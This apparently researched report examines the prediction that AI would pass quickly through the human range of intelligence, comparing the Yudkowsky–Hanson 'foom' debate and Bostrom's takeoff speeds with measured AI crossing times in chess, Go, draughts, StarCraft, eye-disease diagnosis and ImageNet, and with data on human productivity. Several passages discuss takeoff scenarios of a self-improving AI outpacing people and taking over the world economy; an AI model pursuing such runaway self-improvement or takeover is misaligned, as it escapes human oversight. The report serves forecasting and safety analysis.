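# The predicted narrow range of human intelligence and the uneven abilities of AI models

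## The prediction that AI would pass quickly through the human range

From the 2000s on, several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) predicted that machines would take very little time to go from less able than any person to far more able than the best people. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave the prediction its best-known image, a scale of intelligence on which the "village idiot" stands right next to Albert Einstein. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the blogger Scott Alexander later brought the image to many more readers. Along with this prediction came the expectation that a machine able in one field would be able in nearly all of them.

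Progress since then has been far less uniform. AI went from beginner to champion within months in some fields and over decades in others, and by late 2026 a single model could prove famous theorems but still do worse than an ordinary employee at office research. This report uses five terms to compare the old prediction with that record. The *human range* on a task is the span of performance from an untrained or weak human to the best human. *Crossing time* is how long AI takes to get from the bottom of that span to the top. The *narrow-range claim* is that the human range is tiny on any scale that matters for AI, so AI will cross it quickly. The *generality claim* is that a system that is good in one field will be good in most others, because one general ability lies behind them. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level.

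### The village idiot and Einstein

*My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a horizontal line that Yudkowsky often drew in lectures on the future of AI, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He thought this scale was parochial, because people deal socially only with other people and so their everyday sense of stupid and clever covers only the human range. For thinking about AI, he preferred a line that has the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end, with the last two side by side, and that continues to the right past Einstein.

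His argument for redrawing it comes from anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He calls any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks", far smaller than the difference in brain design between the idiot and a chimpanzee. A later introduction to the subject, *Plenty of room above us* (2011), makes the safer comparison with a mouse. It also argues against expecting a ceiling at the human level, because slow neurons and the width of a primate's birth canal helped to set that level, and a machine has neither.

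The list of brain parts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, as one reader pointed out when the essay first appeared. By that test, the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny too. Yudkowsky's point depends instead on the amount of redesign. Evolution took millions of years to get from the ancestors of chimps to humans, but the differences between living humans required no further redesign.

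Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit and said it seemed wrong to him because Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, and attributed the disagreement to culture. At twelve he had read about the Jupiter Brain, a fictional planet-sized computer, and he expected to find something like that on the right, though he conceded that this was generalizing from fictional evidence. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, had noticed academics using a scale closer to Hofstadter's, with mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman and Einstein spaced evenly.

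Readers of the essay looked for a better answer to Hofstadter's remark than science fiction. One suggested that the line could measure either how much design work it takes to produce a mind or what the mind can do. The step from chimp to human is obviously far larger than any step between humans in design work, but this is much less obvious for accomplishment. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two lines would diverge as far as his critics supposed. He did not want to count accomplishments in any case, since a copy of Einstein shut in an asylum would achieve little with the same brain. He imagined a virus that kills enough clever people to shift the whole distribution of IQ down by one standard deviation. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists, because people who would otherwise have managed a McDonald's would grow up thinking of themselves as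 bright and would fill the empty posts.

Much of the essay is about how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Yudkowsky argues that human brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over who gets the meat, and he compares Einstein doing physics to the fastest car built out of Jello. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person who sleeps eight hours a night has time for 5,760 of them in a month. Yudkowsky doesn't give a figure for how long an AI will take to get from the idiot to Einstein. Readers inferred the speed, partly from later books and posts.

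### From a picture to a timetable

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about systems that vastly exceed human intelligence in virtually all areas, and he borrowed the comparison between a village idiot and Einstein to convey how far above people they could be. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports his version, which is that the difference between the two is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom had a separate formula for the speed of growth, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (the effort going into improvement) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). Growth is fast if effort rises steeply or difficulty stays low, and the small difference between the village idiot and Einstein does not establish that either will happen.

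Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length, as Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014) sets out. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He did not rule out a slow takeoff but thought the quicker kinds deserved serious attention. The village idiot example is a warning about perception. A program can improve steadily for years while everyone considers it stupid, then seem to leap when it reaches the range in which people are used to telling each other apart. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant replied that this explains how observers could mistake easy progress for hard progress, but not why progress should be easy. The reply seems correct, since misjudging steady progress makes the result surprising without making the progress any faster.

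Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, illustrates the prediction with dates. It gives rats, chimps and people invented scores on an extended IQ scale, with a warning in capitals that IQ does not work this way. In its example, computers match rats in 2020 and gain two points a year. Alexander then applies the same rate to a different scale.

| | First scale | Year AI gets there | Second scale | Year AI gets there |
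|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as Einstein is above the idiot | 340 | 2190 | 110 | 2060 |

(On the first scale the step from rat to chimp takes fifteen years where two points a year would give ten. Nothing depends on the slip.)

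AI takes 70 years to cross the human range on the first scale and five on the second, although the technology is the same and only the labels are placed differently. The prediction therefore depends on which scale is used, and Alexander prefers the second on evolutionary grounds. He argues that the path from the first rat-like creatures to chimps took about fifty million years and major redesigns of the brain, while the path from chimps to humans took about five million years and very minor changes, and that the difference between an average human and Einstein is random variation. But his second scale does not follow evolutionary time either. It puts 30 points between rat and chimp and 30 between chimp and village idiot, though by his own figures the first step took ten times as long. His real-world example was the board game Go. In about six months, Go programs went from never having beaten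 a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion.

### Four claims that can come apart

Readers of these texts tend to come away with one thesis. It contains four:

- There is much room above humans.
- Human brains differ little in design.
- AI will therefore cross the human range in little time (the narrow-range claim).
- Ability is general across fields (the generality claim).

There is a strong case that machines can surpass human intelligence, if only because transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. But this doesn't establish how long a machine will take to match the best human. The similarity of human brains looks like a better reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) presents this argument in order to dispute it. According to the argument, if imperceptible changes lead from the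 dullest human to the sharpest, AI should pass through the human range very quickly, without spending years as "employable but cognitively limited". Grace objects that the smartest humans may not have a better design than the rest, but may be better instances of the same design.

Grace asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. An enthusiast whose home-made car nearly matches the slowest of them will not necessarily match the fastest soon afterwards. The slow rocket cars are fast ones with broken fuel tanks, which can be fixed in an afternoon. The home-made car goes at two miles an hour because its builder doesn't know how to make it go faster, and it may be two centuries of engineering behind the others. Grace also points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet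 AI passed the level of dead humans years ago and did not then quickly reach the level of living ones.

Genetics gives the analogy some support. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, then the spread reflects a balance between new mutations arising and natural selection removing them. That balance would produce both dull and brilliant people whether an engineer would find it easy or nearly impossible to improve on the human brain, so the spread is weak evidence of how hard the engineering is. Grace allows that the spread would be informative if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

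The narrow-range claim therefore needs the further premise that small differences in design between human brains also take little work for people building AI to cover. One of Grace's commenters suggested that this could hold if computers quickly became better instances of a fixed design, and if a single design could span a wider range of ability than the human one. Grace answered that the state of the art is by definition the best AI anyone has designed, and that it would be strange for a field receiving so much effort to have a good design but only broken, easily fixed copies of it. That was a fair answer in 2015, but it is less convincing now because of how language models learn.

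### Weeks or months, not decades

The expectation that AI would pass quickly through the human range is older than the diagram and rests mainly on the idea that AI could improve itself. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky (2006) took up this idea in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* and warned that an AI might increase in intelligence "extremely fast".

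In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued the point with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was the debaters' word for the sudden jump. By "fast", Yudkowsky wrote, he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Later in the debate he allowed for a slower jump. In *What I think if not why* (2008), a summary of his views, he measured time in computing steps. A 2-gigahertz processor performs roughly 10^15 operations one after another in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. He called the range from a week to a century a narrow window, and added that a jump lasting two years would still be fast enough for his argument.

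Yudkowsky doubted that progress would be gradual because small differences in the process grow into large ones when each improvement speeds up the next. *Hard takeoff* (2008) concludes that only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would keep growth gradual and steer it through the "soft takeoff keyhole". A commenter replied that anyone who can't make quantitative predictions about such a process can't rule out six months while allowing an hour or a day. This objection is hard to answer, because sensitivity to small differences makes the outcome more uncertain and gives no reason to expect it within hours.

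In Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, an AI makes its first breakthrough after nine days, and each breakthrough shortens the wait for the next by about a tenth. The waits form a geometric series, 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + …, whose sum is 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 days, so an unlimited number of breakthroughs would fit into the first three months of the year. By Alexander's dates, the AI is making one every second on the night of March 29. This result assumes that the waits keep shrinking by a tenth. If breakthroughs become harder to find as the easy ones run out, the waits may stop shrinking, and then no explosion follows. In another essay, he described a hard takeoff as a toy AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when he wrote, by February 1.

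Alexander also expected AI to pass quickly through the human range because of hardware. The program that won at Go ran at about 0.5 petaflops (a measure of calculations per second), while the fastest supercomputer of 2016 could run at almost 100, so a human-level AI might become two hundred times faster overnight by moving to a better machine. He thought it might also become more intelligent, because evolution seemed to have turned apes into humans largely by enlarging the brain. Yudkowsky's *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) interprets that history more cautiously. It takes the growth of hominid brains as evidence that extra brain was bringing ever larger gains in fitness, presumably because of better wiring, and not as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size.

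These forecasts are about takeoff, which in this sense begins once an AI can do AI research. Yudkowsky thought it would start with a mind slightly above the human level that could write its own textbooks on AI, or probably well before that. How long machines take to master chess or law exams is a separate matter. If AI takes forty years to go from amateur to champion in some field, that counts against the narrow-range claim, and if it takes only months in another, that supports the claim. Neither result affects the self-improvement argument, because neither requires a machine to improve itself.

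### One general method or many tools

AI researchers distinguish narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI, which can do most of what people do. The Go program of 2016 was narrow. Alexander noted that no AI at the time could pass a first-grade reading test. The generality claim concerns whether the general ability that follows narrow AI arrives as a single ability or piece by piece.

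Yudkowsky wrote in *What I think if not why* that intelligence is mostly about architecture, meaning the basic design of the system that learns, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. His model example was the Bayes net, a compact way of representing causes and effects with probabilities, which works the same for diseases as for burglar alarms. He distinguished being able to learn many things from knowing many things, and counted only the first as intelligence. He also expected a well-designed mind to do more than a human with less data and computation, so a small group of programmers could teach it at first and it could learn the rest from a large pool of electronic data. Generality follows almost directly from this view, because whoever finds the method has a machine that can learn law as well as physics.

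Hanson approached the question through the history of tools. He imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world economy, and asked what would make an investor believe in it. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could speed up the making of better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing any competitors. Hanson argued that most tools need not only a few key ideas but also "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out feedback. In his view, Engelbart's team lacked the human brain's strong feedback loop, in which each gain helped produce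 the next.

Their sharpest disagreement was over Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his time. Hanson's post *I Heart CYC* (2008) defends Lenat's theory that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson observed that if this theory is right, a sudden jump from better architecture is less plausible. He still held this general view in 2014. In a passage that Brundage quotes, he called intelligence a name for being good at many mental tasks through many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it".

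Hanson himself concluded that no single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. But his picture also makes it easy to imagine an uneven machine, with some modules excellent and others poor or missing, while Yudkowsky's picture needs a special explanation for lasting unevenness. The *Superintelligence FAQ* shows how readily people assumed generality. In it, Alexander rejects the idea that an AI would resemble a nerdy human, brilliant with technology and clueless about people. He assumes that general intellect extends to particular skills such as persuasion, and reasons that an intellect far enough above ours might well master it.

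### How language models learn

Most of the general AI systems that followed the debate are built on language models, which neither debater was discussing. A language model estimates which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a text. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first stage of its training. Developers run a very large amount of text through the model, compare each prediction with the actual next word, and slightly adjust the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. They don't specify which subject the model should learn. Predicting the next line takes some mathematics when the text is a proof and some understanding of people when it is a quarrel.

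A later stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Its most productive form uses tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code many times, a program checks the answer or runs the code, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. The method needs fast and reliable checks, and no program can check whether a market analysis picked out what mattered as reliably as it can check a sum.

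The results of pretraining alone bear directly on the argument between Grace and her commenter. Aaronson writes in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* that OpenAI's GPT-2 struggled with grade-school mathematics, while GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate classes in mathematics and science. He says the biggest differences between such models, even before any reinforcement learning, were the amounts of computing power and training data. This is close to the commenter's suggestion of a better instance of much the same design, although the improvement took massive investment rather than a few hours of tinkering. Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. The learning method is compact and works across subjects, as Yudkowsky expected, but it needs an amount of content closer to what Lenat aimed for than to what a small group of programmer-teachers could supply, though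 no one had to type that content in as rules.

Researchers compare models with each other and with people using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark can show how long AI took to cross the human range only if it includes a score from weak or untrained people, a score from the best people, and the dates on which AI passed each. Few fields have kept such records for long, but board games have because their players have ratings and machines have entered their tournaments for decades.

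## How long machines took to cross the human range in games and images

In October 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a series of estimates of how long machines took to cross the human range (AI Impacts, 2020). The series, by Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa, covers four games and one image-recognition test. Their colleague Aysja Johnson made a similar estimate for diagnosing an eye disease. If the narrow-range claim holds for these tasks, all six times should be short, but only one clearly is.

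| Task | Start mark | End mark | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Program at about 800 Elo, 1957 | Rybka passes the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Programs better than beginners, before 1987 | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | Samuel's program, about 1956 | Chinook's match against Tinsley, 1994 | Over 30 years |
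| StarCraft | Bots able to beat new players, 1998 | AlphaStar beats a strong professional, 2018 | About 21 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Algorithm just below expert level, 1996 | Google's algorithm matches eye doctors, 2016 | "Around ten years", though the dates are 20 years apart |
| ImageNet image classification | AlexNet passes untrained people, 2012 | ResNet passes a trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

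The time AI takes to cross the human range equals the width of that range divided by the speed at which AI improves. The narrow-range claim is about the width, so a long crossing may only mean that progress was slow. Chess is the best case for separating width from speed, because people and programs both have ratings.

### Chess

Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

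E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.76. With a 400-point lead, the expected score is 0.91, ten times the opponent's, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts a beginner's rating at about 800 and the highest human rating ever at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. It counts from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM mainframe became the first to play a complete game. The evidence that this program played at about 800 is a diagram in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source. Another chart, also unsourced, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, which can't be right if no program could yet play a full game.

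AI Impacts ends the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association. The highest human rating was then Garry Kasparov's 2851. Going from 800 to 2902 took machines 49 years, a gain of roughly 43 points a year. The crossing takes 40 years if it ends in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ to 2½. AI Impacts didn't use that match because six games are too few to show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. Part of the gap between the two dates is due to hardware, since Deep Blue was a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second and the Swedish testers used an ordinary PC.

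The records show no long standstill or sudden leap behind the average gain of 43 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 as large as ten years of normal progress. The largest, in 2008, equalled four years of progress and came partly from a switch to faster test computers. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found fairly smooth growth of 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. Thompson, Ge and Manso's *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) calculated 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019.

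The ratings also show that the human range in chess is wider than the image of the village idiot and Einstein side by side suggests. A median player is rated about 1000, Carlsen about 2850, and Stockfish, the strongest chess program, about 3620 on one common estimate. The gap is therefore 1,850 points between the median player and Carlsen, and 770 between Carlsen and Stockfish. By the formula, the median player would take about one point from Carlsen in 42,000 games, and Carlsen would take a little over one point from Stockfish in 100. Some sources put the average player at 1500, probably because they refer to more serious players, but even then Carlsen is further from the average player than from Stockfish.

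Elo points are a better unit than ratios for a line like Yudkowsky's, because Elo points add when two distances are put end to end, as lengths on a line do, while ratios multiply. Some readers preferred ratios when a blog at Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, described decades of steady Elo growth. They objected that equal steps in Elo are exponential steps in quality. Measured by the ratio of expected scores, the two distances become 42,000 to 1 and 84 to 1, which makes the human range look even wider.

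The figure for Stockfish is much less certain than the figure for Carlsen. A rating describes a player's results within a pool of opponents, and humans and engines are now rated in almost entirely separate pools. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)* (Banks, 2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 3827, while *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026), from the same group of testers, rated it at 4103. Both lists cover chess variants with shuffled starting positions, and the testers advise comparing several lists. A rule of thumb from a forum thread, *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, converts engine ratings to human ones by multiplying by 0.70 and adding 840. If it holds that far up the scale and for those variants, the two ratings would become about 3520 and 3710.

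Stockfish beats any human even on old or cheap hardware. The size of its lead is uncertain because engine ratings may not match human ones, but this affects the crossing time much less. A participant in the forum thread *REAL ENGINES ELO COMPARED TO HUMANS?* said that a founder of the Swedish list wanted its ratings to match human ones. The participant did not know how well they still matched in 2021. If Rybka's rating of 2902 was 100 points too high and engines gained 50 points a year, the crossing ended about two years later than that rating suggests.

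Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best humans. In 2026 Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 44 points from version 18 to version 19. Yudkowsky was right that there is a lot of room above the best human, at least in chess, but the human range is also wide.

### Six months or thirty years in Go

Go ranks start at 30 kyu for a beginner and count down to 1 kyu, then count up from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong amateurs. Professionals have their own scale, up to 9 dan. A weaker player can take a head start of several stones, and each stone makes up for a difference of about one rank between amateurs.

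Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, concludes that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. The evidence is informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and by contributors to a Go wiki. Fotland warned that the early data are poor, because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Programs may have passed beginner level well before 1987, so thirty years is a minimum for the time they took to cross the human range.

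Go programs kept improving over the next decades, but unevenly. In the Ing challenges, which ran until 2000, programs won prizes for beating strong young players with smaller and smaller head starts. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* records that the head start they needed shrank by a little under one stone a year on average. It dropped from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year and did not change over another three. From 2006 programs improved with a new technique, Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing out many games from it at random. One leading program then gained about one rank a year on a popular Go server.

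Google's AI company DeepMind then built AlphaGo, which combined this kind of search with neural networks trained to choose promising moves and judge positions. In 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first win by a program over a professional without a head start. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, whom many considered the best player ever, 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Grace did not treat a three-game match as proof that AlphaGo was better than Ke Jie, but a new version that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. That is a lead of about 363 Elo points, so the new version would have been stronger than Ke Jie if the old one could have won more than 11% of its games against him.

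The same history gives very different crossing times, depending on where one starts.

| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No win yet over a professional in an even game, September 2015 | Win over Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 6 months |
| Win over an 11-year-old with an 11-stone head start, 1997 | Win over Lee Sedol, March 2016 | About 19 years |
| Beginner level, before 1987 | Win over Ke Jie, May 2017 | Over 30 years |
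| First Go program, 1968 | Win over Ke Jie, May 2017 | 49 years |

Scott Alexander had used the six-month figure to show how quickly AI can pass through the human range. But the figure covers only the last part of that range, because the best programs already held amateur dan ranks by 2013. Even the 1997 program was at roughly 6 kyu, more than twenty ranks above a beginner. It needed eleven stones against a child, but the young players in the Ing challenges were at about 6 dan. Alexander changed his mind about the data in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), where he called Grace's evidence very convincing and described AlphaGo as a big leap at the end of a gradual climb.

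Money explains part of the leap. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier Go programs, often in their spare time. AlphaGo had a large company behind it, and Thompson and colleagues estimate that it had at least 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. Go programs had improved by a stone a year while the field was small, and that rate was a poor guide to what a well-funded laboratory could do.

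### Thinner records

The other crossing times depend on weaker evidence. For draughts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) starts with a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which appeared on television in February 1956. One piece of evidence for its strength is that IBM's share price rose fifteen points when the company showed it to shareholders. A later history of computer draughts gives better evidence, saying that the program easily beat novices. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as a former Connecticut champion, although he did not win that title until 1966.

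The crossing ends in 1994, when the checkers program Chinook played the world champion, Marion Tinsley. After six draws Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer, and Chinook took the title without ever having beaten him. Most of the dates come from Wikipedia, which contradicts itself in several places. Despite these uncertainties, the crossing took at least about thirty years, since Samuel's program was clearly past beginner level by 1962.

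StarCraft is a computer game in which players build bases and armies and fight in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, starts the crossing in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots. They thought it had been possible from the beginning to write a bot that could beat a new player without seeing hidden information. Unlike the other studies, this one therefore starts from when a program could have been built rather than from a program that existed. The crossing ends in December 2018, when AlphaStar, another DeepMind system, beat a professional known as MaNa 5–0. MaNa was about thirteenth in that year's championship standings, so AlphaStar had not yet shown that it could beat the best players. The match was also played in the sequel, StarCraft II, and AlphaStar's advantage depended partly on how fast it could give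 commands.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye from high blood sugar. Tests for it are scored on sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes they clear. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* takes the average of 14 eye doctors as expert level, with 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. An algorithm from 1996 scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it caught more disease than the average doctor but raised more false alarms. Google's algorithm scored 97.5% and 93.4% in late 2016. Johnson calls the time between the two algorithms "around ten years", but those dates are twenty years apart. More importantly, this period leaves out nearly all of the human range, because the 1996 algorithm was already close to a specialist's level. It is unknown how long machines took to get from an untrained person's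 level to that of the 1996 algorithm.

### Objections to reading much into games

Grace's *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015) suggests, based on chess and Go, that general AI will also take some time to get from the least demanding paid work to AI research. One objection is that the chess and Go programs were specialists. Deep Blue could not play draughts, and a general system might improve differently. Grace answered that if an AI is a bundle of narrow skills, each passing slowly through the human range at a different time, its overall performance won't rise suddenly either. This argument doesn't cover an AI that uses a single general method, for which she said only that there was no clear reason to expect faster progress.

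DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go only by playing against itself, and it passed the best humans within hours of starting to train. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* does not count those hours as the crossing time, because the first programs at the level of a weak human had appeared decades earlier, but it allows that the hours may tell us more about future systems. This distinction seems right, since the decades measure how long people took to find the method and build the computers, while the hours measure how long the finished method takes to learn. Chess players had forty years of weaker programs to warn them, but people in a field where nobody had built weaker programs first would have only hours of warning.

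Board games may also be unusual. Grace conceded that chess, Go, backgammon and poker are similar enough that they could all be exceptions, although the programs that play them use different algorithms. Outside board games the evidence was thin. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites the quiz show Jeopardy!, where AI went from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best in two or three years, and guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least ten. There is also a selection effect. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that people only stage contests between humans and computers where both have a chance. Nobody kept decades of records on machine arithmetic, because machines passed people at it almost at once. Long crossings therefore leave better records than short ones, so a list made from good records will contain too many of them.

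If faster computers drove progress in chess, the crossing time mostly reflects how quickly chips improved, and is a poor guide to fields where progress comes from better algorithms or more data. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, which corresponds to about 34 points (log₁₀ 1.38 × 242), nearly all of the yearly gain. By their analysis, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go.

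The 88% figure probably overstates hardware's contribution. Software improved over the same years, so a comparison of ratings with computing power attributes some of the software gains to hardware. Tests that hold the hardware fixed can separate the two. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer became about eight times faster in those years, but the old version needs about 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. On that evidence, hardware explains 30–50% of recent progress. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a test in which a modern program on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. Better software could therefore have shortened the time chess programs took to cross the human range, even without faster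 hardware.

The same figures allow a rough check on Alexander's argument that a human-level AI could become far more capable overnight by moving to a machine two hundred times faster. At 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a 200-fold increase would add about 560 points in chess, a quarter of the distance from a beginner to the best human. The gain would probably be smaller near the top, where extra computing power helps less.

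Minds might gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Grace roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points, compared with 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware. At 300 points per doubling, a 200-fold increase, or between seven and eight doublings, would cover the entire human range. Grace extrapolated this figure from the modest correlation between brain size and intelligence among living people, whose brains typically differ in size by around 10%, and called every step of the estimate problematic. It still shows that Alexander's argument requires a kind of AI that gains several times as much from extra hardware as chess programs have.

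### The short crossing in image recognition

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and its yearly contest tested how well programs could identify what was in each picture. A program got five guesses per picture and was counted correct if any of them was right. In 2010 the best program was wrong on 28.2% of the pictures. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that made deep learning famous, cut that to 15.3%, and in 2015 another network, ResNet, reached 4.5%.

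*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) marks the start of the crossing with five people, the researchers and some friends, who tried the task with no time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The end mark is one person who had practiced on several hundred pictures and then got 5.1% wrong. This is a small sample of human performance, but the crossing is short whichever of the five it is measured from. AlexNet had already beaten the worst of them by 2012 but not the best, so measuring from the best makes the crossing even shorter.

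This case fits Yudkowsky's line much better than chess does. Programs spent at least fourteen years below the level of an untrained person, then took only three more to pass a trained one. The crossing was short partly because deep learning had just arrived and made progress unusually fast, and partly because the human range is narrow. One reason it is narrow is that almost nobody trains to sort ImageNet pictures, whereas people have studied chess for centuries and its champions train from childhood.

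A reader of Grace's 2015 article had made the same point about chess. The gap between a beginner and a champion reflects both differences in general intelligence and years of practice, and people may choose to compete at games like chess because practice helps so much. If so, machines could take a long time to cross the human range in chess even if the range of general intelligence is narrow. Testing this would require comparing people, or AI systems, with the same amount of practice at a task, and none of the six crossing times comes from such a comparison.

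## How much human abilities differ

A median chess player has almost no chance against Magnus Carlsen, although their brains have the same design. The claim that human intelligence spans a narrow range depends on what causes this difference in skill.

### From twofold to fiftyfold

In 1957, William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, published a study of how much researchers differ in productivity, using publication records from national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven. AI Impacts cites his results as showing that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of *The Science of Science*, reports the same pattern in later data on more than three million authors. The number of papers per author follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that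 its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most authors publish very little, and a few publish orders of magnitude more than the average.

Shockley's explanation was that a scientist has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper, such as finding a good problem, making progress on it, knowing when to stop and write, and profiting from criticism. If p₁ to p₈ are the chances of clearing each hurdle, the rate of publication N is proportional to their product:

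N ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

A scientist who is twice as good as a colleague at three hurdles and equal at the other five will publish eight times as much. One who is a third better at all eight will publish ten times as much. A tenfold gap in output therefore doesn't require a tenfold gap in any ability.

Paper counts also reflect things other than ability. Some laboratory technicians have their names on more than a hundred papers, and some scientists split one result across several papers. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) explains that if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations, citation counts can be extremely unequal even when scientific ability is not.

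In data from 61 experiments, a typical programmer in the slower half took about twice as long to complete a task as a typical one in the faster half, according to Prechelt (1999), *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*. The best-known ratio, 28 to 1, is wrong. It comes from a 1966 experiment in which Grant and Sackman timed twelve professionals and reported 170 hours of debugging for the slowest and 6 for the fastest. Prechelt reexamined the raw data and found that the ratio mixed people who worked at a terminal with people who had to wait two hours for each result. Separating the two groups cut it to 14 to 1, and leaving out three programmers who had worked in assembly language, which is more laborious, cut it to 9.5 to 1. Even this compares the slowest person with the fastest, and such a ratio tends to grow as more people take part. Prechelt preferred to compare typical members of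 the two halves.

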